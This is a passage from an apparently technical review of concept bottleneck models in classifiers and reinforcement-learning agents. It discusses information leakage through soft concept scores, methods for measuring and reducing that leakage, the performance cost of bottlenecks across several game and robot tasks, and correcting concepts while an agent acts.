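Their clearest experiment used images of handwritten digits, with every four and five removed. They trained a concept predictor to judge whether each digit was a four and whether it was a five. The correct answer was always no, so the true concepts contained no information about the digit. They then froze the predictor and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. The second network was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

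This happens because a classifier's probability depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and a nine may lie closer to that boundary than a zero does. The scores therefore indicate roughly where each image sits among the others. The second network can use that information, even though the distinction between odd and even numbers had no influence on the predictor. In a DoorKey agent with a frozen *g* and soft scores, the "door open" score could likewise vary with where the agent stands, because the images differ.

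Mahinpei and colleagues also removed a concept that the task needed. The model had to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but its bottleneck had units for only two of them. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A model given only the true signs of those two numbers could reach an AUC of at most 0.875, because when the signs differ, the missing number decides the answer and the model can only guess. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two named units also predicted the sign of the missing number with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

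Adding a spare, unlabelled unit for the missing concept was not a reliable remedy, because the unit often failed to capture that concept and sometimes contained information about the named ones. Training the units to be uncorrelated did not help either, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Rounding helped more. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial datasets whose concepts contained no information about the answer. Soft concepts still led to high accuracy, but rounding them to hard ones brought it down to about 0.5, where it should be. The paper also estimated the concept predictor's uncertainty by running it several times with random parts switched off. Averaging the soft predictions from these runs let information through again, but averaging the rounded predictions didn't.

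*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) later exposed this extra content by changing images imperceptibly so that a bottleneck model's final answer changed while every predicted concept stayed the same. The attack succeeded on 57 percent of the bird photographs, and on 36 and 27 percent of the images in two sets of drawn shapes. Because the answer depends on the image only through the concept layer, the change must have passed through the scores underneath the yes-or-no predictions. The bird model predicted concepts poorly, making 15 or more mistakes on about half of the images. The attack also searches for such changes deliberately, so the success rates indicate how much room the scores leave for hidden information, not how much a model normally uses.

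### Measuring leakage and reducing it

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leaked information about the task from leaked information about other concepts. A door score that contains the distance to the goal has *concepts-task leakage*. If it also contained the position of the key, which is another concept on the list, it would have *interconcept leakage* too. Interconcept leakage is usually less harmful to interpretability and may help a model correct its own errors, since the door score would still contain the key's position if the key's own value were wrong.

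The same paper says that hard models cannot leak by definition, as long as the concepts are learned separately from the task. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, can together capture a good deal about simple images. The two claims can both be true. One rounded value cannot contain a hidden distance, but a long list of them can identify an image quite precisely, and the concepts' names may have little to do with why the list is useful.

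Leakage is hard to measure because that requires estimating how much information a set of continuous values contains. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) train classifiers to estimate how much information the concept values contain beyond the concepts themselves. The measure correctly tracked leakage in synthetic data, where they controlled the amount. Its stability depended on the classifier, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. Their results for real bottleneck models were only preliminary.

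Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, try to reduce leakage during training. They use *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Their objective is to maximize

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C)

where X is the image, Z the network's internal features, C the concepts and Y the answer. The first two terms reward concepts that the features support and that predict the answer. The last one penalizes concepts for everything they retain about the image, with β setting the strength of the penalty. In the door example, the third decimal would cost about 3.3β and would survive only if it improved the prediction enough.

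Galliamov and colleagues tested two versions of the penalty on three image datasets. The table gives the results of one version on the bird photographs. The leakage score measures impurity within individual concepts, and lower is better. For the last column, they removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the species.

| Model | Species correct | Leakage, all concepts | Leakage, best half removed |
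|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, parts trained separately | 64.4% | 3.8 | 14.3 |
| Hard, trained jointly | 65.0% | 4.3 | 15.7 |
| Soft, trained jointly | 70.8% | 4.7 | 16.3 |
| Soft, trained jointly, with the penalty | 72.6% | 2.0 | 13.2 |

(The accuracies are lower than those of Koh and colleagues because the training set-up differs.)

Removing important concepts raised the score far more than the penalty reduced it. This is consistent with the argument about incentives, and suggests that adding a missing concept would help more than penalizing the model for compensating for its absence. The hard model with separately trained parts also scored 3.8, although it should not leak by the definition above, so the score probably measures more than leakage.

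It is also unclear why the penalty works. It should reduce the information a model retains about the image, but Galliamov and colleagues found that penalized models retained more than ordinary bottleneck models. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful information along with the noise. They also tried six values of β, but the results were inconclusive. The penalty consistently reduced leakage across the models they tested, but it may not do so through the mechanism the formula describes.

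*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a different safeguard. An ordinary model learns to predict each concept from its unit in the bottleneck. This ensures that the unit contains the concept, but the unit can also contain other information. The proposed model also learns to predict the unit's value from the concept. If "door open" is true in two images and the unit outputs 0.970 for one and 0.979 for the other, the concept cannot predict the difference, so training can penalize it.

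If the list is incomplete, the designer first has to discover that something is missing. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing soft with hard concepts, because a large advantage for soft ones suggests that the list doesn't suit the task. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for contradictions between the named concepts and the features a network learns by itself. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and knows only the distances to the North and South Poles. Moving towards one pole should mean moving away from the other, but going underground shortens both distances. The contradiction points to a missing concept, depth. In 50 simulations of this world, their measure distinguished a round Earth from a flat one, provided it weighted the network's features by their relevance to the task.

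*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes that leakage needs fixing. It argues that when the concept list is incomplete, the usual measures of interpretability do not show leaky models to be any worse, so the claim that leakage makes models less interpretable is unfalsifiable. One of its examples has 22 concept units alongside 500 unlabelled ones. It adds that people can still correct the concepts in a leaky model if training prepares the model for corrections.

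This is a fair challenge to vague complaints, and a policy without leakage would do badly in the corridor. However, at least one harm is testable. People who saw only the named concepts could not predict when the corridor agent will choose "done", and an experiment could measure how often they get it wrong. Five hundred unlabelled units are also less misleading than a code hidden in a named unit, because anyone can see that the unlabelled units are there.

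### What has been tested in control

Almost all of this evidence comes from classifiers, and the scores do not apply directly to reinforcement learning. Concepts-task leakage is defined relative to a correct answer for each image, but an agent has only rewards, which are often delayed. A researcher could replace the correct answer with the best action or the return, but nobody seems to have published such a measurement for a concept policy.

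Grupen comes closest, with agents that learn to act in teams. He was concerned that joint training might succeed by "hacking" the concept estimates, so he compared it with a sequential version in which reward could not affect the concept predictor. The comparison made him confident that the joint version had no such unfair advantage. It does not rule out the sort of leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found with a frozen predictor, because that leakage could help both versions.

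He also ran a more direct test, replacing every agent's concept estimates with the true values from the environment. If the agents rely on information hidden in the estimates, the replacement removes it and their performance should fall. In the corridor, for example, the true value of "door open" is exactly 1 at every step, so the agent would lose the information it uses to stop in the right place. But reward could fall even if the estimates contained no hidden information, because an action head trained on scores around 0.97 may never have received a 1.000 and may respond badly to it.

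Leakage may also explain the odd result in Pong, where the concepts Raman and colleagues selected did better against the alternatives when the concept values were predicted. Margeloiu and colleagues saw a similar advantage for predicted values in the x-rays.

LICORICE has both of the main protections when its concepts are categorical, because it freezes *g* and passes on only the most probable value. But a hard value tightly restricts information only if it has few possible settings. "Door open" has two, while one of the Pong concepts has 704, enough to carry about 9.5 bits. If *g*'s errors on that concept depend on the rest of the image, the action head may be able to use them.

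### High reward with wrong concepts in Pong

Leakage can occur even when concept accuracy is perfect, as with the door score. Inaccurate concepts are a separate problem, and the Pong runs of Ye and colleagues are the most striking example. The rewards below are scaled so that 0 means losing every point and 1 means matching the score of an agent that received the true concepts. "First states" is the simple method of labeling only the first states the agent meets.

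| Source of labels | Number of labels | Reward | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LICORICE, true labels | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| LICORICE, true labels | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| LICORICE, true labels | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| First states, true labels | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| LICORICE, GPT-4o labels | 3,000 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| LICORICE, GPT-4o labels | 5,000 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

With 1,000 true labels, the agent won by about 20.6 points out of a possible 21, although on average between four and five of its seven concept values were wrong at any moment.

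This is possible because the action head trains on the predicted values and never receives the true ones. Suppose *g* always places the ball one pixel too low. The action head learns which way to move the paddle when the predicted position is 41, and the error doesn't affect the reward, even though the ball is really at 40. A more extreme predictor could swap "open" and "closed" in every DoorKey image. Its error on that concept would be 100 percent, but an action head trained on its output could still act perfectly. To earn reward, the action head needs states that require different actions to receive different predictions, consistently enough for it to learn from them, while a person reading the predictions also needs them to match their names.

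Agents with the same error rate can perform very differently. In the two rows with an error of 0.74, the agent that learned from true labels earned 0.91 of the reference reward, while the one that learned from GPT-4o's labels lost every point. GPT-4o misjudged the ball's vertical position relative to the paddle in 99 percent of the images that Ye and colleagues checked. If those mistakes followed no stable pattern, the action head could not have learned to compensate for them.

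The error rate may also exaggerate how wrong the concepts are. In Pong, Ye and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if it matched exactly, even though the concepts have between 88 and 704 possible values. In Boxing, they accepted anything within five pixels. Predicting 41 for a Pong ball at 40 therefore counts as the same error as predicting 5. Many of the wrong values may have been near misses, which would help to explain the high reward, but Ye and colleagues did not report how far off they were. Some of the errors may also fall on concepts that hardly affect play, such as the paddle's jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes), which an agent can probably play well without.

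For continuous or finely divided concepts, the average distance from the true value would be more informative than the share of exact matches. A small average distance would still not make the values safe to edit, because an action head that has learned to compensate for a constant error may choose a worse action when someone supplies the correct value.

### Passing extra information on purpose

Since a short list of concepts often omits something the task needs, some designers give the network an open route for the rest.

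One such route is the *concept embedding*, the kind of vector that the multi-agent system ELV uses in place of a single number for each concept. It mixes a vector for "present", c⁺, with one for "absent", c⁻, according to the probability p that the concept is present:

ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

In a comparison by Galliamov and colleagues, an embedding model called IntCEM identified 75.9 percent of the birds, against 70.8 percent for the ordinary soft model. On a more varied set of everyday images, it matched a network with no bottleneck. It also had the highest leakage score in the comparison, 8.7 against 4.7.

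The drawback is that a value no longer has one meaning. The network computes c⁺ from the image, so the vector for an open door can differ between open doors and can include the distance to the goal. A person can set p to 1, but this only selects c⁺, along with any other information it contains. The same caution applies to the meanings that Sun and colleagues found for ELV's concepts.

A *side channel* leaves the concept values as they are and adds a second path around them. Opsahl and Antun call such designs hybrid models. In two of theirs, the final layer receives the predicted concepts together with features that skip the bottleneck. A third predicts the concepts one after another at different depths of the network, and its final layer receives both the concepts and the last set of features. The concept labels helped the network learn, and the side channel supplied information the labels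 left out, so the hybrids were generally more accurate on images of birds and drawn shapes than both an ordinary bottleneck model and a network without concepts, especially with few training images.

Hybrid models give up the guarantee that decisions depend only on concepts. In control, so do the "soft" policies of Zabounidis and colleagues, which also pass unnamed features to the action head. Such an agent may turn left for reasons unrelated to its concepts. Correcting a concept may also have little effect. Galliamov and colleagues make this criticism of a side-channel model that Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022).

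Havasi and colleagues also proposed an alternative that keeps the single path. Their autoregressive model predicts the concepts in sequence, so each prediction can use the earlier ones. In the comparison by Galliamov and colleagues, it identified 76.1 percent of the birds with a leakage score of 3.9, making it as accurate as the embedding model with less than half the measured leakage. Its weakness is that the concepts are no longer predicted separately, so a mistake in an early one can affect later ones. A version for control tasks would be worth testing because many concepts in a game depend on one another. In DoorKey, for example, "can move right" follows from the agent's position and the state of the door.

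CDE, the exploration method of Mao and colleagues, goes furthest and uses concepts only to help the agent learn. The concepts are outlines of objects. For the task of opening a microwave, a language model names the door handle as the relevant object, and a vision-language model marks its pixels in the image from a camera on the robot's wrist. The agent turns each image into an embedding with one vector for when the object is visible and one for when it isn't, and it learns to redraw the outline from the first of these vectors. The reward at each step is

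environment reward + weight × redrawing error (limited to between 0 and 1)

The agent gets a bonus when the error is large, so it seeks out views of the object that it cannot yet redraw well. After training, the agent no longer needs the vision-language model.

The agents succeeded in 88 percent of attempts on average across five simulated manipulation tasks, and in 44 percent when Mao and colleagues removed the bonus. The bonus helped most with opening the microwave, where it raised success from 20 to 90 percent. The agents did slightly better without it at opening a cabinet, which takes little interaction with the object.

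When Mao and colleagues corrupted the outlines until only a quarter of the pixels were right, CDE still succeeded at least 70 percent of the time in every task. An agent that received the outlines as part of its input fell to 30 percent in one task. In a task with a stove knob, the model's outlines hardly overlapped the true ones (0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet CDE outperformed every baseline. With outlines that poor, the bonus may have worked mainly as a general incentive to look at unfamiliar things.

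CDE has no bottleneck, so the outline the agent redraws shows only whether it can locate the handle. Nobody can tell from the outline why the agent chose an action, and correcting the outline does not change the action.

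## How large the performance cost is in experiments

LICORICE agents earned between 0.99 and 1.00 of the reference reward in all five of their tasks. Ye and colleagues used as their reference an agent that also acts only on concepts but was trained on the true concept values. The ratio therefore measures only the reward LICORICE lost through wrong predictions, not the total loss from using a concept bottleneck. If the concept list omits something the task requires, both agents lack it, and the ratio stays close to 1.

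### Three agents to compare

To measure the whole cost, researchers would have to train three agents on the same task, with the same amount of play and equal care in choosing the settings. An unconstrained agent acts on the full observation and earns an average reward U. Another agent acts on the true concept values and earns T. The concept policy acts on predicted values and earns P. The total cost then has two parts:

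U − P = (U − T) + (T − P)

U − T is the performance lost because the concept list gives the same values to some states with different observations. T − P is the performance lost to prediction errors. LICORICE's score is the ratio P/T.

Suppose the goal in DoorKey moved between attempts and the concept list did not include its position. The unconstrained agent might earn 0.95, the agent with true concepts 0.60 and the concept policy 0.594. The ratio P/T would be 0.99, even though the bottleneck had reduced the agent's reward by 37 percent.

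Either part can also be negative. An agent with the true concepts doesn't have to learn to interpret images, so T can exceed U if the unconstrained agent was trained too briefly or with poor settings. P can exceed T if the predicted values leak information that the true ones lack. A small total cost may therefore mean that the bottleneck is harmless, or that the unconstrained agent was weak.

LICORICE does not include an unconstrained agent for comparison, but in most of its tasks the maximum score limits how much the concept list could have lowered performance. The reference agent reached the maximum in PixelCartPole (500) and Pong (21), so the concept list did not lower the score in either task. In the two grid worlds it scored 0.97 and 0.91 out of a possible 1, so the loss was at most 0.09. In Boxing it scored about 86 out of a possible 100, so the loss could have been as much as about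 14 points.

### A team that learned to drive in circles

Zabounidis and colleagues trained an unconstrained agent alongside their concept policies in a simulated game of tag. Only the defending team learned. In each game, the attackers followed a randomly chosen script: sweeping along the left side towards the goal, sweeping along the right side, or acting at random. Each observation was a list of numbers giving the position, velocity, orientation and tagged status of every agent.

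All the networks trained for 10 million steps. The "hard" policy, a strict concept policy, had 13 to 28 concept outputs, depending on team size. The "soft" policy had a vector of unnamed features as well as concepts for range, strategy and target. The unconstrained network had a layer of 128 unnamed features and no concepts. The table gives the share of simulated games that the defenders won, with the standard deviation between training runs in brackets.

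| Players per team | Unconstrained | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 (0.07) | 0.83 (0.01) | 0.51 (0.35) |
| 3 | 0.16 (0.06) | 0.74 (0.01) | 0.55 (0.31) |
| 5 | 0.31 (0.04) | 0.78 (0.04) | 0.32 (0.01) |

The hard policy won significantly more games than either alternative at every team size, so by this measure the bottleneck improved performance. However, the unconstrained team had hardly learned the game. Zabounidis and colleagues observed that it drove in circles and constantly tried to tag, whatever its opponents did. They call this a local minimum, a poor solution that small changes to the network do not improve. The defenders also win whenever time runs out, and a third of the attacking teams moved at random, so a team that did nothing useful could probably have won about as often as the unconstrained team.

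The comparison is also uneven because the concept policies learned from a true label for every concept at every step, while the unconstrained agent learned from reward alone. Some of these labels amount to advice. The "target" label identifies which opponent a defender should chase, and it doesn't change until somebody tags that opponent, so that the defender doesn't waver between two equally close ones. The "strategy" label identifies which script the attackers are following.

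Advice of this kind explains little of the gain. When Zabounidis and colleagues trained the hard policy with only the relative position and orientation of each opponent, it still won 80% of the two-a-side games and 72% of the three-a-side games. A program can compute both concepts geometrically from numbers already in the observation. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the network compute where the opponents are relative to the agent.

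An unconstrained agent could get the same benefit by predicting these concepts as a side task while acting on everything it observes. Without such an agent in the comparison, we can't separate the benefit of the labels from any harm caused by the bottleneck. The soft policy is the closest to such an agent, but it was not trained on the position and orientation labels.

The opposite ablation shows how much a poor concept list lowers performance. With range, strategy and target but no position or orientation, the hard policy won only 23% of two-a-side games and 27% of three-a-side games. The soft policy, which adds unnamed features to the same list, won 51% and 55%. The action head evidently needed the opponents' positions, which the soft policy had to learn from reward. Some of the soft policy's training runs did nearly as well as the hard policy with position and orientation included, but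 others did far worse, and with five players a side it failed to learn at all.

Zabounidis and colleagues also report faster and more stable learning, based on learning curves from five runs of the two-a-side game. The hard policy's small standard deviations are consistent with this, although they come from only two runs at each team size. Because some policies got worse later in training, the researchers kept the best version from each run. The table therefore shows each method near its best and understates how unstable training was.

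Prediction errors did little harm to the hard policy's performance in simulation. When a program supplied the true concept values during play, the win rate rose by between 1 and 8 percentage points, and none of the gains was statistically significant. By the test Grupen used, this is also evidence against heavy reliance on leakage, even though the predicted positions were typically off by about a third of a unit on a scale from −1 to 1.

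The network's value estimate also branches off after the concept layer, so the hard policy learned with a critic that used only concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues did not measure the critic's accuracy, but it was evidently good enough for the actor to learn to win most of its games.

The order reversed on real robots, where in 20 two-a-side games each, the unconstrained team won seven, the hard policy five and the soft policy two. The two-game gap between the unconstrained team and the hard policy could easily be chance, but the fall in the hard policy's win rate, from 0.83 in simulation to 0.25, is too large for that. Its concept predictor was trained on simulated motion, and on real motion it named the wrong target 92 percent of the time, up from 20 percent in simulation. The unconstrained team's circling had never depended on the opponents, so the move to real robots could do it little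 harm.

### Go with 64 clusters

*Prism*, a preprint by a single author, reports the only experiment that shows both a near-zero and a near-total performance loss. The method first trains an ordinary agent and freezes the layers that turn an observation into features. The K-means algorithm then sorts the features from many positions into 64 clusters, so that positions with similar features share a cluster. These clusters serve as the concepts, in place of human-defined ones. Finally, a new policy learns to act on the cluster number alone.

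This bottleneck is very narrow. Each of the 49 points on a 7×7 Go board can be empty, black or white, which allows about 2 × 10²³ arrangements, although the rules forbid some. The policy receives only one of 64 numbers. The table compares the bottlenecked agent with the unconstrained agent in Go, against the program GnuGo, and in the Atari game Breakout.

| Task | Measure | Unconstrained | Bottleneck | Random play |
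|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, PPO | Games won | 98.5% | 99.1% | 3.5% |
| Go, DQN | Games won | 54.5% | 64.1% | 3.5% |
| Breakout, PPO | Reward per life | 15.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Breakout, DQN | Reward per life | 9.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The DQN agent scored higher at Go with the bottleneck than without it. *Prism* attributes this gap to random moves that only the unconstrained agent still made during evaluation, rather than to any benefit from the bottleneck, but it did not test this by turning those moves off. For PPO, the difference is within the noise.

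Other results in the same paper suggest that GnuGo is a poor test of whether 64 concepts are enough for good Go. One agent learned by imitating GnuGo, and its features were so uniform that every position in play fell into the same cluster. Its bottleneck policy therefore received no information about the board, yet it won 98 percent of its games.

The same thing happened when the paper transferred the PPO agent's policy to the DQN agent's clusters. One way of matching the two sets mapped all 64 old clusters to a single new one, and the resulting fixed policy won 97.2 percent of its games. A player cannot put two stones on the same point, so such a policy presumably works through the legal moves in a fixed order of preference. Since a player that ignores the board can win 97 or 98 percent of its games, a score of 99.1 percent is almost no evidence of how much information the bottleneck preserved.

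*Prism* also tests whether the clusters cause the agent's moves. In each of 500 positions, it replaces the assigned cluster with five others in turn, and the chosen move changes in 69.4 percent of the 2,500 trials. But the policy receives only the cluster, so the cluster must determine the move, and the figure measures how often two clusters lead to different moves. The reported p-value, 8.6 × 10⁻⁸⁶, matches a test against a change rate of 50 percent. If the cluster had no effect, the change rate would be zero for a policy that always picks its highest-ranked move.

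An ablation is more informative. When the experimenter replaced the policy's moves in one cluster, which contained only 15.4 percent of positions, with random legal moves, the win rate fell from 100 to 51.8 percent. Doing the same to the most common cluster, which contained a third of positions, lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. So for this policy, at least, winning depended on which legal moves it chose.

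A more basic objection is that nobody has interpreted the clusters. They also change when K-means starts from different random numbers. Agreement between repeated runs was 0.21, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so a cluster found in one run may have no close counterpart in the next. The Go result therefore concerns the performance lost by replacing continuous features with a few discrete values. Concepts chosen by a person could reduce performance more, because K-means works on features that training has already fitted to the game.

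### Why the same method failed at Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. According to the paper, the failure occurs because the right move depends on the ball's speed and direction, which a cluster of similar-looking frames does not record. Frames that need opposite moves end up in the same cluster.

That is aliasing, but missing velocity probably explains only part of the performance loss. The unconstrained PPO agent earned 15.1 per life using the same features that K-means clustered, so the features must have contained the information it needed, and the clustering discarded it. A player can probably do much better than random by keeping the paddle under the ball, which requires knowing only the horizontal positions of the paddle and the ball.

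Sixty-four clusters are few even for representing the positions of the ball and paddle. Dividing the ball's horizontal position, the ball's height and the paddle's position into ten steps each gives 1,000 combinations, and including four directions of travel gives 4,000. The clusters also may not separate frames by where the ball is, because k-means groups frames by overall similarity, and the number of bricks left in the wall may affect that more than a ball a few pixels wide.

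Pong is another game with a ball and a paddle, but there a concept bottleneck did not reduce performance. The difference is in how much information the bottleneck can carry. A choice among 64 clusters carries at most 6 bits at each step, while the Pong agent's seven finely divided concepts can carry about 45 bits and describe how things move as well as where they are.

### Copying a trained agent

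The Breakout policies learned by imitation, which provides another way to measure the performance cost. In *policy distillation*, a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the actions of a trained agent (the teacher). *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) applies this method to concepts, turning a trained deep network into a policy that people can interpret.

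This approach makes the performance cost easier to measure because the teacher is an unconstrained agent with which the student can be compared. LICORICE lacks such a comparison. The student also needs no critic, which removes one possible cause of failure. If the student performs badly despite accurate concepts and plenty of examples, the most likely cause is the concept list.

The training loss even shows how much the concepts reveal about the teacher's choices. Suppose a Breakout teacher moves left in 40 percent of frames, moves right in 40 percent and stays still in the rest. A student whose concepts contain no useful information can only reproduce these overall frequencies, and its average cross-entropy cannot fall below

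−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.05

Now suppose the student is given the concept "the ball is to the left of the paddle", which is true half the time. When it is true, the teacher moves left in 80 percent of frames and stays still in the rest. When the ball is to the right, the teacher moves right equally often and otherwise stays still. The loss can now fall to about 0.50, and the drop of 0.55 measures how much information the concept provides about the teacher's move.

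In *Prism*'s Breakout experiment, the loss stayed at about 1.11 for the PPO agent's student and 0.98 for the DQN agent's student, however long they trained. According to the paper, a student reaches this level by learning only how often its teacher makes each move.

Distillation can overstate the performance loss, though, because a student that lacks the concepts to copy its teacher may still have enough for an equally good policy. For example, a teacher might pass an obstacle on the left when the wall behind it is dark and on the right when the wall is light, even though the colour doesn't matter to the task. A student without a concept for the wall's colour can't predict which side the teacher will choose, so it may waver in front of the obstacle. A policy that learned from reward using the same concepts could always go left and perform just as well as the teacher.

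Small errors can also add up, taking the student off the teacher's usual path and into states for which it has no examples. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee a high reward, so the trained student's reward is a better measure of the drop in performance than its agreement with the teacher.

### Object concepts for a robot arm

All the tasks so far have a state that can be described in a short list. Simulated household manipulation is harder to describe this way, because a camera image of a kitchen contains far more than such a list can name. The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* tests its concept-bottleneck world model in this setting. Before any reinforcement learning, the model trains on LIBERO-90, a collection of human demonstrations for 90 simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks something up and puts it somewhere.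 The concepts mostly record whether an object, such as a bowl or a wine glass, is in the scene. The model predicted them with a mean accuracy of 91.9 percent on demonstrations not used in training, although many of the objects were small or partly hidden.

How good that is depends on how often each object appears. If a wine glass were present in eight of the 90 tasks, and all tasks were equally common, a model that always answered "absent" would be right 91 percent of the time. The objects in a scene stay the same for most of a demonstration, so a model that recognises the scene can recall which objects it contains. That is easier than tracking a ball, or a door that may open at any moment.

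High concept accuracy doesn't show how well the arm performs. The dissertation names DreamerV3, a standard agent with a world model and no concepts, as the baseline for performance, but its results compare only models that contain the bottleneck layer. These models differ in whether concept labels supervise the layer and whether training encourages the concepts to be distinct. The evidence that the bottleneck does little harm is that the main objects remain recognisable to the eye in predicted camera images. Even a numerical comparison with DreamerV3 would not measure how much performance a strict bottleneck loses, because this layer also passes on unlabelled "unknown" concepts.

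After learning one task, the arm had to adapt to a changed version of it. The model with concept labels adapted better than the unlabelled versions when the target object was different, and when other objects blocked or cleared the arm's path. It had no clear advantage when only the starting position of the object or the arm changed. We would expect this, since the concepts covered which objects were present but not where they were. Position also mattered in the tag game, where leaving it off the list of concepts cut the win rate by more than two thirds.

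### Where the cost is small and where it is large

Results on many tasks support the view that concept bottlenecks barely reduce performance. Concept policies reached the maximum score in Pong and PixelCartPole and came near it in two grid worlds. Delfosse and colleagues report that their agents play Atari games about as well as ordinary deep networks. In tag, the strict concept policy was the best of the three, although the unconstrained policy was weak.

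In all of these tasks, a few numbers describe nearly everything that matters, and the designers knew which ones. Zabounidis and colleagues call it unsurprising that the hard policy won, because they had designed its concepts to be sufficient. A complete list of positions and velocities is the state in a more convenient form, so a bottleneck built from it discards little besides the screen's appearance. Published results may also be biased towards success, since researchers whose first list of concepts fails will usually improve it before writing the paper.

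The evidence for a large performance loss comes from fewer tasks but shows bigger effects. The Breakout agent lost 98 percent of its reward. The tag team without positions fell from 0.83 to 0.23, and Raman and colleagues' CartPole agent never got above 38 out of 100 with only two binary concepts. The concept lists in these games were obviously too coarse, and better ones would have fixed the problem. This defense of bottlenecks is weaker when nobody can write down the state, as with a robot arm that has to judge how full a cup is or how firmly it is holding a sponge.

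Motion is what is most often missing from concept lists that otherwise look complete. A pole that leans slightly to the right may be falling or swinging back upright, and the two cases can need opposite pushes. The list needs a concept for motion even if the predictor receives several frames or has a memory. In the tag network, for example, a recurrent layer stores information from earlier observations, but that information reaches the action head only through the concepts.

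The tag team won most of its games without a velocity concept. The attackers follow three fixed scripts, so their positions are probably enough to predict where they will go. The team might do worse without a velocity concept against attackers that learned to feint, and Zabounidis and colleagues name training the attackers as a next step.

Boxing would be a good first task for filling the gaps in this evidence, because it is the only one of LICORICE's five tasks in which an unconstrained agent could score much higher than the reference, and the other two agents already exist. It would also be useful to train an agent on a DoorKey grid with a moving goal, once with the goal on the concept list and once without it, because the experimenter would know in advance which fact was missing.

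## Correcting concepts while the agent acts

An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept value with another, usually the true one, and the action head chooses an action from the new value. Suppose a DoorKey agent is holding the key in front of the locked door, but its concept predictor outputs "door open: true". An intervention would change that value to "false" before the action head chooses.

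1. The concept predictor *g* receives the image and predicts all twelve concept values, one of them wrong.
2. Before the action head *f* uses the list, someone compares it with the image and notices that the door is closed.
3. They change "door open" to false and leave the other eleven values as they are.
4. *f* computes action probabilities from the edited list. Opening the door now gets most of the probability, where stepping forward did before.
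5. The agent opens the door, the next image arrives, and *g* predicts every concept afresh.

The correction lasts for one step because it changes a concept's value but not the network's weights. A lasting repair would require changing the policy itself.

Step 3 can go wrong when concepts depend on each other. If *g* wrongly predicts that the door is open, it probably also predicts "can move right: true". Correcting only "door open" then produces a list in which the door is closed but doesn't block the way. This never happens in DoorKey, so *f* may not respond usefully to it. Even so, changing "door open" alone was enough in the two DoorKey examples from Ye and colleagues.

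The replacement must also be in a form that *f* accepts. With hard concepts, the corrector picks another value. Zabounidis and colleagues overwrite the probabilities of discrete concepts and the values of continuous ones. If *f* receives raw scores, the corrector has to decide what score counts as "true", since a raw score has no upper limit.

### Why one correction can matter more, or less, than in a classifier

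When someone corrects a concept in an image classifier, the correction affects only the answer for that image. With an agent, a correction can also affect later images and actions, because what the agent sees next depends on what it has just done.

Without help, the DoorKey agent walks into the closed door and stays where it is. The next image is identical, so *g* makes the same mistake again, and the agent may spend the rest of the attempt there. Correcting one value at one step gets the agent through the door and thereby determines the whole reward. After that, the prediction "door open: true" is correct.

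In CartPole, by contrast, a predictor that gets the pole's velocity wrong will probably get it wrong again a moment later, when the pole has moved. Correcting one frame out of 500 helps very little, so somebody has to keep correcting the predictions.

Corrections also take the agent to new states. An agent that always got stuck at the door has had little practice in the second room, and both *g* and *f* may perform badly there. This makes the benefit of correcting a concept hard to estimate from a fixed set of images, so researchers have to run the agent with the correction and measure the reward.

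### Adding errors and taking them away

Ye and colleagues did this in four of their five tasks, leaving out Pong. Because LICORICE's predictors were fairly accurate in these tasks, the researchers first added errors. In DoorKey, DynamicObstacles and Boxing, they changed each concept value at random with a probability of 0.2. In DoorKey, this alters about 2.4 values per step on average and leaves every value unchanged in only about 7 percent of steps. In PixelCartPole, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each value. This noise is small relative to the cart's position, which ranges from −2.4 to 2.4, but large relative to the pole's angle, which ranges from −0.2095 to 0.2095.

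They then corrected one concept at a time and ranked the concepts by how much each correction raised the reward. Finally, they corrected the top-ranked concept, then the top two together, and so on down the list. The noise reduced reward in all four tasks, and reward rose as they corrected more concepts.

The loss was much smaller in DoorKey than in PixelCartPole or DynamicObstacles. Even without corrections, the DoorKey agent kept more than 80 percent of the optimal reward. This may be because the errors were random at every step, so an agent that misjudged the door at one step would probably judge it correctly at the next and lose little time. In DynamicObstacles, even a brief error can do serious harm, because one wrong move can make the agent hit a ball. A real predictor tends to repeat its mistake on the same image, so the experiment may understate both the harm from a real error and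 the benefit of correcting it.

In Boxing, reward stayed below 90 percent of the optimum even when all eight concepts were correct, although the same method had earned the full reference reward from its own predictions. Perhaps *f* had adapted to the predictor's errors and did worse with true values. The two results may also use different scales, since the reference agent scored about 86 points out of a possible 100.

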